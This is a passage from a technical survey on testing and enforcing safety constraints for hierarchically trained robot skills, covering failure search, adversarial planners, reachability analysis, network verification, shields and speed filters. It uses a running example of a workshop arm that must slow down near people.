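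They searched for failures by drawing many random starting states, running the robot from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeating this until the robot failed. They also tried replaying the starting states that had led to failures in training. The table gives the median, over five agents, of the expected number of episodes needed to find one failure.

| Task | Random testing | Replaying training failures | Learned predictor |
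|---|---|---|---|
| Driving without hitting a wall | 1,000 | – | 5 |
| Humanoid standing without falling | 110,000 | 10,000 | 33 |

In the median case, the predictor reduced the number of episodes by a factor of 198 for driving and 3,100 for the humanoid. With importance sampling, it also reduced the number of episodes needed to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three, from 11,000 to 750 for driving and from 510,000 to 15,000 for the humanoid.

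The method assumes that earlier versions fail more often than the final one, and in similar ways. Fine-tuning an anchored skill can reverse the first assumption, because the earliest version is the reference, which may fail least often. A designer could instead train the predictor on failures of an unanchored or weakly anchored copy, although those copies may fail in different states. Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests alongside the predictor. If the random tests find several failures, the designer uses their estimate of the failure rate, so a poor predictor at most doubles the amount of testing.

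*Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) applies the approach to newer robot policies. A network scores the risk of each terrain for a simulated four-legged robot, and the tests use risky terrain more often. The improved system switches between the original policy and one tuned on risky terrain. Based on about 120,000 runs for each system, the estimated failure rate was 3.58 in 10,000 for the original policy and 1.47 in 10,000 for the improved system. Failures included falls, hard collisions, getting stuck and running out of time.

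They also tested a real arm that puts a banana on a plate. The estimated failure rate fell from 11.15% (95% interval 6.2% to 16.7%) to 3.72% (1.3% to 6.6%). Each estimate came from only 50 trials, weighted so unevenly that, by a standard measure, they were equivalent to about 12 equally weighted ones.

He and colleagues use the same risk network to choose training data, switch between policies and select tests. This saves work, but one error in the network can affect all three. A dangerous state with a low risk score gets little extra training, may not trigger the switch and rarely appears in the tests. The weights make the estimate correct on average, but a single set of tests could easily miss the failure.

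### Searches on vision-language-action models

In *FATE-VLA*, Kanwal, Valle and colleagues (2026) searched for scenes in which robot policies fail to pick up an object. After each simulated test, they retrained a simple classifier on the results so far. In one version of the method, they generated candidate scenes, ranked them by how different they were from earlier tests and ran the first one in which the classifier predicted a failure. The table shows the share of 200 tests that failed, averaged over ten runs of each method. The last column gives the best of four versions.

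| Model | Random scenes | Scenes chosen for variety | Learned search |
|---|---|---|---|
| EO-1 | 36.7% | 38.0% | 60.0% |
| GR00T-N1.6 | 35.6% | 36.5% | 65.3% |
| π0 | 54.0% | 55.5% | 73.7% |
| OpenVLA | 95.3% | 95.7% | 97.5% |

Most of the gain came from the classifier, since varying the scenes alone did almost nothing. Kanwal and colleagues report that GR00T-N1.6's success rate dropped from 64.4% to 34.7%, but this was because the search chose harder scenes, not because the model changed. Without importance weights, the failure rate on those scenes does not estimate the failure rate in normal use. It also counts task failures, such as failing to lift a carrot, which are not safety violations.

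Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RedVLA*, searched for safety violations directly. They first ran a policy in a harmless scene to see where the gripper moved and grasped, then placed a hazardous or fragile object in one of those places and ran the policy again. If no violation followed, they moved the object closer to the gripper's path and retried, up to ten times. The instruction stayed the same, and the task remained possible.

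The search produced violations in 64.9% of trials with OpenVLA, the lowest rate of the six models, and 95.5% with π0.5, the highest. The average was over 95% for violations that can happen in a single moment, as with the workshop rule, and 66.1% for those that require two events in order. Most violations happened while the robot was carrying out the task, not after it had stopped functioning. OpenVLA's lower rate probably reflects its weaker ability, since a robot that seldom gets far into a task has fewer chances to do harm. Violations were easy to provoke, but these figures don't measure how often they would occur in unadjusted scenes.

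The planner's input can matter as much as the scene. *SABER* (2026) found that small changes to the wording of instructions increased constraint violations by frozen VLA policies. If a planner writes the instructions for its skills, tests should therefore vary the wording too.

*ROBOGATE* (Kim, 2026) used a two-stage search to map where a scripted robot controller starts to fail. The first stage spread 20,000 simulated trials evenly over conditions such as friction and object weight. The second stage ran another 10,000 trials in conditions where the success rate was between 30% and 70%. A designer testing a hard constraint needs to find where violations first appear, so they would have to concentrate trials where failure rates are much lower.

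ROBOGATE also requires zero collisions before a policy passes. Its standard test for VLA models has 68 scenarios. Even if these were random samples of normal use, a pass would only support an upper limit of about 4% on the collision rate.

The result can also depend on the simulator. Kim fine-tuned GR00T-N1.6 and measured 97.65% success in one simulator but no successes in the 68 scenarios of another. All seven VLA models scored zero in the second simulator, which may point to a problem with the set-up as well as with the models. Either way, a search that finds no failures in one simulator is weak evidence of how a skill will perform in a real workshop.

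### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing chooses what happens throughout a run, whereas the searches so far choose a starting state. Kim describes it as using reinforcement learning to find the most likely sequence of events that ends in a failure.

At each step, a testing agent picks a disturbance, such as a sensor error or a movement by a person nearby, while the skill responds as usual. The agent's reward is the logarithm of the disturbance's probability, with a large penalty if the run ends without a violation. Log probabilities add up over a run, so the agent maximises the probability of the whole sequence of disturbances.

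Suppose the workshop arm moves too fast if a person leans in during three steps in a row, and the probability of leaning in is 10% at each step. The total log-probability of that sequence is 3 × ln(0.1), or −6.9. The arm also moves too fast if a sensor loses track of the person, which has a probability of 1 in 10,000 and a log-probability of −9.2. The agent would learn to produce the leaning sequence because it is ten times as likely.

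The result is a specific, plausible sequence, which makes it useful for repairs. It does not give the overall violation rate, which would require adding up the probabilities of every sequence that leads to a violation. The agent may also settle on one failure and miss others, so designers should run it several times.

### A planner trained to provoke violations

For a hierarchy, the most relevant disturbance is the planner. A designer can freeze the skills and train a second planner to make them break the rule. This adversarial planner has the same choices as the real one, including which skill to call, when and with what code, but it earns reward for violations instead of task success. If it succeeds, the skills depend on the real planner to keep them safe.

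In the closest experiment, Shi and colleagues trained an adversary against a fixed walking controller that had been used in an underground robotics competition. The adversary could change the commanded speed and direction, as a planner would, by up to 0.5 metres per second and 0.5 radians per second. It could also add errors of up to 3 degrees to the robot's measured tilt, or push its feet with up to 15 newtons. None of the three alone made the robot fall, but any two together did. This controller would have passed a test that varied only the planner's commands, so tests with an adversarial planner should also include realistic sensor errors and disturbances.

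In simulation, the adversary also learned to exploit the surroundings. It turned the robot towards the edge of some stairs before making it fall, but skipped the turn on flat ground. A planner can cause the same kind of failure by starting a skill from a bad state.

When Shi and colleagues rewarded the adversary for lowering the controller's own reward, it learned to make the robot walk badly rather than fall. For the workshop, an adversarial planner should therefore earn reward for fast motion near a person, not for failed placements. A smaller reward for coming close to the speed limit would help, because violations may be too rare at first to learn from.

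Fixing one weakness can leave others. In a simple test, Shi and colleagues allowed sideways pushes in one direction only and fine-tuned the controller to resist them. A new adversary then made it fall with pushes in the opposite direction. Designers therefore need to train a new adversary after each repair. People are a poor substitute, since only three of 100 volunteers with a robotics background could make a simulated robot fall in the five minutes each was given.

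In *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) penalise the adversary for each step it interferes, so it learns to act only at a few critical moments. In a hierarchy, the same penalty would help to identify which of the planner's decisions are dangerous. Zhang and colleagues alternate between training the adversary and the motion policy, which can make the policy more robust, but the skills must stay fixed during a final test.

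An unrestricted adversarial planner may find sequences of skills that no useful planner would choose. The designer can limit the adversary's KL divergence from the real planner over a whole run and calculate how high its violation rate could be. If both planners use the same skills in the same surroundings, their runs differ only because of their choices, so the KL divergence between their violation rates cannot exceed the total KL between the planners.

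Suppose the real planner completes 30,000 runs without a violation, which puts the upper limit on its violation rate at 1 in 10,000 runs. By the two-outcome formula, any planner within 0.1 nats of it breaks the rule in at most 2.3% of runs. Always taking the shortcut past people puts a planner 6.9 nats away, and at that distance the formula's bound is 80%. The adversarial planner's actual violation rate shows how close a planner that seeks violations can get to the bound. If training did not find the worst strategy, the true maximum lies between that rate and the bound.

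### Reachability analysis

Reachability analysis can prove that a system will not break a rule, whereas testing can only reveal violations. Starting from a whole set of states, software calculates a region that contains every possible next state, given any action the skill might take and any disturbance within stated limits. It repeats this for each later step. If no region overlaps the forbidden states, the system cannot break the rule during those steps.

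The calculation can also work backwards from the forbidden states to find the states where a violation is already unavoidable. Suppose the workshop arm is moving at 1 metre per second, must stay below 0.25 metres per second when anyone is within reach, and can slow down by 2 metres per second each second. It needs 0.375 seconds to slow down enough, and a person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 0.6 metres in that time. If that person is less than 0.6 metres outside the arm's reach and walking towards it, braking is already too late. Tests that start only when someone is within reach would miss the decision that caused the violation.

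The proof depends on the accuracy of its model. Zhao and colleagues list known equations of motion as a requirement of several reachability-based methods, which some designers also use to restrict actions during training. The workshop model would need reliable limits on how quickly the arm can brake and how fast people can move. If the model's limit is walking speed and someone runs, the proof no longer applies.

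The other difficulty is the size of the state space, which a standard method divides into a grid. With 50 values per variable, six variables need about 16 billion cells, and that is around the most variables grid methods have usually handled. An arm with seven joints has 14 variables for its positions and speeds alone, which would need about 6 × 10²³ cells. A designer can reduce the workshop problem to three variables (the arm's speed, the distance to the nearest person and that person's speed), which need only 125,000 cells. The designer must then assume the worst about everything the simplified model leaves out.

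Statistical certificates fall between tests and proofs. They give an upper limit on the failure rate and the confidence that it holds, as the 3/N limit does in a simple form. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) develops certificates for sets of starting states, using importance sampling to cover failures that a search for individual examples might miss.

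Delgrange and colleagues use statistical guarantees on their room models to avoid analysing a large neural network. To reuse the guarantees with different planners, they estimate how often each entry state occurs under a planner that chooses at random. This gives wide coverage, but a trained planner may favour entry states that a random one rarely produces.

### Neural-network verification

Neural-network verification proves a statement about a network's output for every input in a given range. For the workshop, the statement could be that whenever a person is in reach, the skill's mean commanded speed is at least 4.75 standard deviations below the limit. If this holds for every posture, object position and skill code, the chance of a command over the limit is at most one in a million per step under any planner. None of the tests above can give a bound that holds for every planner.

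A simple method passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers. If an input lies between 0 and 1, a unit that doubles it and subtracts 1 has an output between −1 and 1. Repeating this through every layer gives a range that is certain to contain the true output but may be far too wide. For example, if two units each copy that input and a third subtracts one copy from the other, the true output is always zero, but the method gives a range from −1 to 1.

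Exact methods avoid this by splitting the problem into cases. Many networks use units that are either on or off, and the network is a simple linear function within each on-off pattern. Fifty units that could be either on or off could produce about 10¹⁵ patterns. Current tools rule out most patterns without checking them one by one, and they can handle much larger networks if the input range is small, such as slight errors in one image. A safety rule covers a much wider range because it has to hold for every posture and every position of a person.

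The kind of input matters as much as the network's size. The four-legged robot that He and colleagues tested has a network with about 190,000 weights and 48 inputs, such as joint angles, so an engineer can write down the range to check. One of their VLA policies receives camera images of about 442,000 values (3 × 384 × 384). It is hard to specify which of those images show a person within reach, so even stating the rule to be proved is hard.

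Verifying the network alone covers its commands but not the arm's motion, and the arm may still be moving fast from an earlier command when a person steps in. To prove the full rule, the designer has to combine the network's verified output range with a reachability model of the arm. Any further tuning of the skill invalidates the proof.

### Comparing reference, anchored and unanchored skills

To find out what an anchor preserves, a designer has to compare the tuned skill with its reference and with a copy tuned without the anchor. A suitable test for co-trained skills has five steps:

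1. Collect starting states in which the rule applies or soon will. Include states from pretraining, from both planners' handovers and from searches, and keep them out of the training data.
2. Train the unanchored copy with the same reward and number of updates as the anchored skill, but with the penalty weight at zero.
3. Run all three skills from the same states with the same codes and random seeds, and record violations at every step.
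4. Run all three skills with the old planner and again with the new one.
5. Search for violations by each skill separately, combine the states found, and run all three skills from the combined set with new random seeds.

Combining the states makes the comparison fair. If the designer searched only for the anchored skill's violations, the reference would look safer because nobody had searched for its violations.

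New seeds are necessary because the worst result in a large test is partly bad luck. Suppose a skill has a 1% chance of a violation on every trial, and the designer runs ten trials in each of 1,000 states. About four states will show two or more violations, so the worst state will seem to have a violation rate of at least 20%. Repeating the test in those states with new seeds would correct the error.

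The designer should report the violation rate near people, the rate in the worst state after retesting, and the average KL. The table uses invented results for the workshop arm to show why average KL is not enough. Its KL columns give only the part of the average over all states that comes from states near people.

| Skill | Violation rate near people | KL, old planner (nats) | KL, new planner (nats) | Violations over all steps, old planner | Violations over all steps, new planner |
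|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 1 in a million | 0 | 0 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 5 million |
| Anchored | 1.2% | 0.00001 | 0.02 | 1 in 830,000 | 1 in 420 |
| Unanchored | 50% | 0.0006 | 1.24 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 10 |

With the old planner, the KL contributions of all three skills are close to zero. But in 300 trials near people, the unanchored skill would break the rule about 150 times and the anchored one about four times, while the reference would almost certainly never break it. Reading down a column shows the effect of changing the skill, and comparing the two planners in one row shows the effect of changing where the robot uses it.

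The report should also include success rates, because a skill that hardly moves will break few rules. If no skill breaks the rule, the designer should report the 3/N limit instead of a rate of zero.

None of the studies described so far makes this full comparison for skills tuned together with a planner, though another study may. The closest is by He and colleagues, who tuned the walking policy with a behaviour-cloning penalty to limit drift, then compared the resulting system with the original policy on matched runs. They did not include a co-trained planner or an unanchored copy, and they counted all task failures together.

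Even so, their matched runs show that a lower overall failure rate can hide new failures. Among 119,920 pairs, the new system succeeded in 681 where the original had failed, but it failed in 335 where the original had succeeded. The test favoured risky terrain, so these counts do not show how often such changes would occur in normal use. Some of the 335 may also be due to chance, since two runs can diverge after one different action. Running the original policy twice with different seeds would show how many results change by chance alone. The designer could then inspect the remaining new failures for violations of the rule. Under a hard constraint, those violations matter no matter how many old failures the tuning has fixed.

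## Freezing, filters and shields around tuned skills

Instead of anchoring a skill, a designer can freeze it and train something new beside it, or add a component that blocks forbidden actions even if the skill has diverged little on average. Some of these methods can enforce a rule in every state they cover, but they need things an anchor does not, such as a model of the robot's surroundings or a reliable sensor.

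### Frozen skills with something new beside them

A frozen skill gives the same action probabilities for the same input as before, so tuning cannot make its actions less cautious for that input. It can still break a rule more often if a new planner calls it in new states. It also cannot improve, so designers usually add a part that can learn.

*SKILLS* (Vezzani, Tirumala and colleagues, 2022) freezes the old skills and adds a new, untrained one. A planner called the scheduler picks which skill to run, frozen or new, and for how many steps. The frozen skills produce useful experience early on, and the new skill learns from all of it. On four simulated block-lifting and stacking tasks with rare rewards, this was the only method tested that learned consistently. The alternatives included fine-tuning the old skills and using a KL penalty towards them.

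But the frozen skills do not restrict the final behaviour. In one experiment with seven pretrained skills, the scheduler rarely used the new skill at first. After roughly 2,000 episodes it began to choose it more often, and eventually the new skill ran more than any other. For most of their results, Vezzani and colleagues ran the new skill alone for whole episodes and treated it as the solution to the task. That skill is trained only to maximise the task reward. If the workshop arm learned a new "place" skill this way, it would still have the careful original but would no longer use it.

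A smaller addition is a residual policy, which corrects the frozen skill's actions. *Residual Skill Policies* (Rana, Xu and colleagues, 2022) introduced ReSkill, which came second to Skill-Critic among the learned drivers on the racing track. The frozen skill outputs an action a′, a second network outputs a correction δ based on the state, the skill code and a′, and the robot carries out a′ + δ. With this correction, skills taken from simple scripted controllers could handle physical changes that those controllers had never encountered. Rana and colleagues note that the correction gives the agent full control over its actions. The correction can therefore also cancel the frozen skill's cautious behaviour.

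Capping the correction would prevent this. Suppose the frozen "place" skill never commands more than 0.15 metres per second when a person is in reach, and the safety limit is 0.25. If the correction cannot exceed 0.09 metres per second in any direction, the commanded speed cannot exceed 0.24, whatever the state or planner. But the designer must first prove that the frozen skill never exceeds 0.15, for example by neural-network verification, and a cap this tight may leave the arm too little room to learn.

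Cao and Borrelli (2025), in *Constrained Policy Optimization via Sampling-Based Weight-Space Projection*, restrict the training instead. They start with a controller that they can prove safe and add a network whose output is initially zero. Before each update they measure safety on a set of test runs. Let g be a safety measure that is zero or below when a run is safe, and let Δ be the change in the network's weights. An update has to satisfy

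g + (slope of g) · Δ + (L/2) · ‖Δ‖² ≤ 0

where L limits how quickly the slope can change. The last term allows for the worst curvature within that limit, so a policy that starts out safe on the test runs stays safe on them after every update. A trust region allows the same amount of movement at each update, but here the room for movement in a dangerous direction shrinks to nothing as g approaches zero. Small steps therefore cannot add up to a violation.

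The guarantee depends on the accuracy of L and on the choice of test runs. Cao and Borrelli start from an optimistic estimate of L and raise it when a step shows it was too low. They recommend test runs that cover the worst cases, but don't specify how to choose them. Their experiments used a regression problem and a simple simulated control task, both far easier than controlling a robot arm among people.

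### Shields built from a model

A shield checks actions before the agent carries them out. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, construct one before training begins:

1. Write the rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must hold always, next or eventually.
2. Build a coarse model of the surroundings that includes everything they might do. It needs no probabilities.
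3. Combine the rule and the model into a game in which the surroundings may make any move the model allows.
4. Find all the states from which the agent can keep to the rule forever, whatever the surroundings do.
5. During training and use, allow only actions that are certain to lead to another of these states.

The example is a water tank that must neither overflow at 100 litres nor run dry. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, up to 1 litre per second flows out, and the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds. The shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, because up to 6 litres could flow in before it may close. A check covering only the next second would allow the valve to open at 97 litres, when it might already be too late to prevent an overflow.

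The shield can either give the agent a list of safe actions or replace an unsafe action after the agent chooses it. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield blocks an action only if it could lead to a violation in some world consistent with the model. A shield for the workshop arm would therefore allow any new posture or route that obeyed the rule, whereas a KL penalty discourages harmless changes along with dangerous ones. The guarantee holds only while the surroundings behave as the model allows, so it would no longer apply if a burst pipe added 5 litres per second to the tank.

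*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) uses a simpler check. A learned policy proposes a change to a simulated grid, such as disconnecting a line, and the shield simulates the result one step ahead. If any line would carry more than 98% of its thermal limit, the shield blocks the proposal and takes no action. The table shows average results from 20 runs of up to 200 steps, each with a forced line outage. A peak loading above 1 exceeds the thermal limit.

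| Controller | Steps completed | Peak loading | Blocked actions per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single policy | 50 | 1.21 | 0 |
| Single policy with shield | 158 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| Hierarchy with shield | 200 | 0.85 | 0.25 |

Malik describes safety as an invariant that holds regardless of the policy's quality, but the shielded single policy still exceeded the limit on average. An outage can overload other lines before the shield has any action to block, and Malik describes no check that doing nothing is safe. Malik acknowledges that the one-step simulation can also miss an overload that builds up slowly. The hierarchy did much better, but its shield blocked only one action every four runs, so most of the improvement probably came from the policy's own choices.

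### Shields that learn which skills are safe

Looking further ahead usually requires a model of how the surroundings will respond. Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, avoid this by learning the probability that a whole skill will run safely. Options are skills with conditions for starting and stopping. The method defines an option's safety as

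P(safe | s, skill) = E[ product of P(safe | sₜ, aₜ) over the skill's steps ]

The difference from a one-step check can be large. At the earlier violation rate of 1.2% per step near a person, a 100-step skill has only a 30% chance of finishing without a violation.

Hand-written logical rules determine how safe each step is from sensor readings. A critic network learns to estimate the safety of the whole skill. After each step, the critic's training target is that step's safety multiplied by its estimate for the rest of the skill, or by one if the skill has finished.

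The shield multiplies the planner's probability for each skill by the critic's estimate of that skill's safety, then rescales the results to sum to one. This makes unsafe skills less likely without blocking them. For example, if the planner gives "place" a probability of 99% and "wait" 1%, and the critic rates them 50% and 100% safe, the shielded planner still calls "place" 98% of the time. To enforce a hard constraint, a designer would have to forbid any skill whose estimated safety fell below some threshold, and an unsafe skill could still get through if the critic overrated it.

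Ascari and colleagues tested the method in a simulated town where an agent had to avoid pedestrians. On one map, each move had a 30% chance of repeating the previous one, so braking late could fail. With a pretrained critic, the shield led to 99% fewer violations than an expected-cost constraint on the same skills, and 98% fewer than a one-step shield on individual actions. With a critic that learned alongside the planner, the reductions were 80% and 75%. These results assume correct rules and noise-free sensors.

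The skills were fixed. A fixed skill's safety from a given state does not depend on how often the planner calls it, so the critic can learn from any planner's runs and stay accurate when the planner changes. Tuning a skill, however, makes the critic's estimates out of date. Option shielding therefore suits a tuned planner over frozen skills better than it suits co-training, in which both levels keep changing.

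A learned component can also adjust actions instead of choosing between skills. In *Constraint-Aware Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Action Scaling*, Dawood, Siddiquie and colleagues train a regulator that scales the agent's actions according to predicted constraint violations. On simulated movement tasks, it led to up to 126 times fewer violations than earlier methods. However, the regulator can only respond to violations it predicts.

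### Cost-constrained tuning of vision-language-action models

SafeVLA, a 2025 method for fine-tuning vision-language-action models, instead puts the safety cost into training and uses no shield afterwards. It maximises task reward subject to a limit on expected total cost, using a cost penalty whose weight is adjusted during training. As with other expected-cost constraints, safe runs can offset unsafe ones.

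Tayal and Nambi (2026), in *ShieldVLA*, replace the average with a measure of the worst moment. Let ℓ(s) be a safety margin that is negative during a violation. Leaving out discounting, the reachability value of a state is

V(s) = max over policies of [ min over time of ℓ(sₜ) ]

A negative value means every policy eventually breaks the rule from that state. The formula takes the lowest margin over the whole run, so safe moments cannot offset a violation.

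ShieldVLA trains a critic to estimate this value for each state and action. If the estimate for the policy's preferred action is above a threshold, the update optimizes only task reward. Otherwise it optimizes only safety, moving the action in the direction that raises the critic's estimate. The safety margins come from a vision-language model that scores camera images on questions such as how close the nearest obstacle is. A simple statistical model then calibrates these scores against whether each training run contained a violation.

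The table compares the two methods over 200 test episodes per environment. An episode counts as a success only if the robot reached its goal without a violation.

| Environment | Success, SafeVLA | Success, ShieldVLA | Cost, SafeVLA | Cost, ShieldVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple car | 0.22 | 0.32 | 2.66 | 1.30 |
| Small wheeled robot | 0.34 | 0.54 | 14.6 | 6.90 |
| Household robot, navigation | 0.59 | 0.68 | 1.82 | 1.44 |
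| Household robot, fetching | 0.34 | 0.49 | 8.98 | 5.50 |
| Robot arm, reaching | 0.34 | 0.45 | 13.4 | 3.50 |

Tayal and Nambi report that ShieldVLA lowered safety cost by 57% on average and raised success by 0.13. The success figure matches the table, but the costs in the table give an average reduction of 47%, or 55% if the costs are added up before the reduction is calculated. ShieldVLA was clearly safer than SafeVLA by any of these figures, but its cost stayed above zero in all five environments, so it reduces violations without eliminating them.

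Some of the remaining violations may occur because the critic estimates an action's value by averaging over the states that might follow. Suppose that 99% of the time an action leads to a state with value 1, and the other 1% of the time to a state with value −5. The average is 0.94, so the critic can rate the action as safe even though it leads to a violation one time in a hundred.

The method also needs enough experience near violations, which Tayal and Nambi say is hard to get when unsafe events are very rare. The workshop arm would have this problem. *SafeDojo* (2026) uses a learned video model to predict future safety costs during tuning, which makes its safety depend on another set of learned predictions.

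### Low-rank updates with a recovery policy

*SLowRL* (Daneshmand, Omar et al., 2026) combined partial freezing with a run-time filter on a real four-legged robot, the Unitree Go2. It used low-rank adaptation (LoRA) to tune a walking or jumping policy from simulation. LoRA freezes each layer's weight matrix W₀ and adds BA, the product of two thin trainable matrices. At rank one, the lowest possible, this trains about 99% fewer parameters than full fine-tuning.

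The filter checks the robot's state at every step. If it predicts a violation, such as leaning too far, it switches control to a separate recovery policy that returns the robot to a stable standing position. Daneshmand and colleagues trained this policy in simulation with varied masses, friction and pushes. The table gives the number of failures, such as falls and collisions, during fine-tuning, averaged over four random seeds.

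| Method | Trotting | Jumping |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning, no filter | 14.25 | 69.0 |
| Full fine-tuning with filter | 7.5 | 17.5 |
| Low-rank fine-tuning with filter | 0 | 2.0 |

The filter prevented many failures, but even with the filter, full fine-tuning averaged 17.5 failures on the jumping task. Low-rank updates prevented most of the remaining failures. It is unclear from the paper whether these counts come from simulation or the real robot. The text also reports no failures for the low-rank method, but the table lists two for jumping. In the real-robot experiment, which measured learning speed, low-rank updates raised the average jumping reward from −19 to −7 in 60 minutes of tuning, while full fine-tuning levelled off near −15.

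Low-rank updates probably helped by keeping changes in behaviour simple. For a simplified one-layer model, Rottman, Tonin and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting Low-Rank Adapters and Policy Stability in GRPO Fine-Tuning*, derive an upper bound on KL divergence from the reference that depends on the rank. But a low rank limits the kinds of change tuning can make to a layer more than the size of those changes. If one output of the workshop skill's last layer sets the arm's speed, changing only that output's weights is a rank-one update. Tuning could therefore make the arm much faster even at the lowest rank.

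The filter is also limited by its safe region, which people designed by hand. Daneshmand and colleagues found that learning the region in simulation often failed because the learned boundaries did not match the real robot.

### A speed filter for the workshop arm

The workshop rule is simple enough for a filter with no learned parts. Take the braking and walking speeds from the reachability example. If the nearest person is d metres outside the arm's reach, they need at least d/1.6 seconds to come within it. In that time the arm can slow down by 2d/1.6, or 1.25d, so the highest safe speed is

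v_max = 0.25 + 1.25 · d

The filter passes on any command below the limit and scales down any above it. It works the same way for every skill, skill code and planner, however rarely a person is near.

The filter doesn't keep the skill useful. An arm that can no longer place objects can still stay within the speed limit, so the designer needs an anchor to preserve the skill's other abilities. Because the filter enforces the rule, the designer can choose the anchor's strength mainly for task performance.

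An anchor can also make the skill less dependent on the filter. Suppose the extra reward for moving fast near a person is again 13.8 times the KL temperature, so that without a filter the anchored skill gives a fast command half the time. If the filter is on during tuning and makes a fast command produce the same motion as a slow one, the extra reward disappears. The best policy then keeps the reference skill's rate of one fast command in a million. Without the anchor, nothing would favour slow commands over fast ones, and the rate could take any value.

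The table assumes that when someone is in reach, the filter misses them on 1 in 1,000 steps, independently of the skill's command. For the skill tuned without an anchor, it also assumes that half the commands near people are too fast.

| Set-up | Fast commands near people | Violations near people |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor, no filter | 50% | 50% |
| Filter during tuning, no anchor | 50% | 1 in 2,000 |
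| Anchor during tuning, filter added afterwards | 50% | 1 in 2,000 |
| Anchor and filter during tuning | 1 in a million | 1 in a billion |

The last figure depends heavily on the skill and the filter failing independently. If they use the same camera and it misses a person, both will behave as if nobody is there. Nearly every missed detection could then become a violation, raising the rate to about 1 in 1,000. Giving the filter a separate sensor may therefore improve safety more than a stronger anchor would.

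### How filters fail

The filter's model can be wrong. Suppose a heavy part in the arm's grip means it can slow down by only 1 metre per second each second. The arm is moving at 1 metre per second, the filter's limit for a person 0.6 metres out of reach. If that person walks towards it, they come within reach after 0.375 seconds, when the arm is still moving at about 0.63 metres per second. The designer has to assume the weakest braking and the fastest approach that could occur, which makes the arm slower the rest of the time.

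Out-of-date positions cause similar failures. *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) added a collision filter to a frozen vision-language-action model. The filter changes each action as little as possible to keep the gripper away from obstacles. One version measured obstacle positions perfectly at the start of an episode and never updated them, while the other tracked objects with cameras at every step. The table gives the share of episodes with a collision, averaged over four groups of simulated tasks.

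| Filter | Still obstacles | Moving obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 76% |
| Positions measured once | 21% | 71% |
| Positions updated every step | 27% | 27% |

Measuring positions only once worked slightly better when nothing moved but was almost useless when something did. In the workshop, a person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 0.8 metres in half a second, so if positions arrive every half second, the filter has to assume that everyone is 0.8 metres closer than at the last reading.

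Even the tracking filter left collisions in 27% of episodes. It protects only the gripper, so the rest of the arm can hit things. Tracking errors may also contribute, since the system estimates each object's shape only once and uses the object's last known position when the arm blocks it from view. The mathematical guarantee covers the shapes and positions in the filter's model, which may not match the real objects.

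Sometimes no safe action is left. Suppose a person steps out from behind a shelf 0.2 metres beyond the arm's reach while the arm is moving at 1 metre per second. Even with full braking, the arm is moving at 0.75 metres per second when the person comes within reach. The designer can prevent this only by treating every hidden area as if it might contain a person, so that the arm slows down in advance. Park and colleagues' filter makes an emergency stop when it finds no safe action, but stopping is not always possible or safe. A robot in mid-jump cannot stop, for example, which is one reason to train a recovery policy.

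Skills can also come to rely on the filter. Alshiekh and colleagues consider two ways to set the reward when the shield replaces an agent's unsafe action. If the unsafe action receives the reward that the safe replacement earned, the agent has no reason to avoid it. If it receives a penalty, the agent may learn to avoid it, but this isn't guaranteed. They conclude that, in either case, the shield has to stay on after training. Cao and Borrelli raise the same concern about filters that correct a policy's output, because the underlying policy has no guarantee of its own.

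A filter may also put the skill into unfamiliar states. A skill pretrained at full speed has rarely been trained on states where the arm moves more slowly than commanded, so its anchor may provide little useful guidance there. Running the filter during pretraining would train the reference skill on these states.

The designer can detect reliance on the filter by recording each command before the filter changes it, measuring the KL divergence on those commands, and counting how often the filter intervenes near people. If interventions become more common during tuning, the skill is getting less safe even though the arm has not yet broken the rule. Running the tuned skill in simulation with the filter off would show how many violations to expect when the filter fails.
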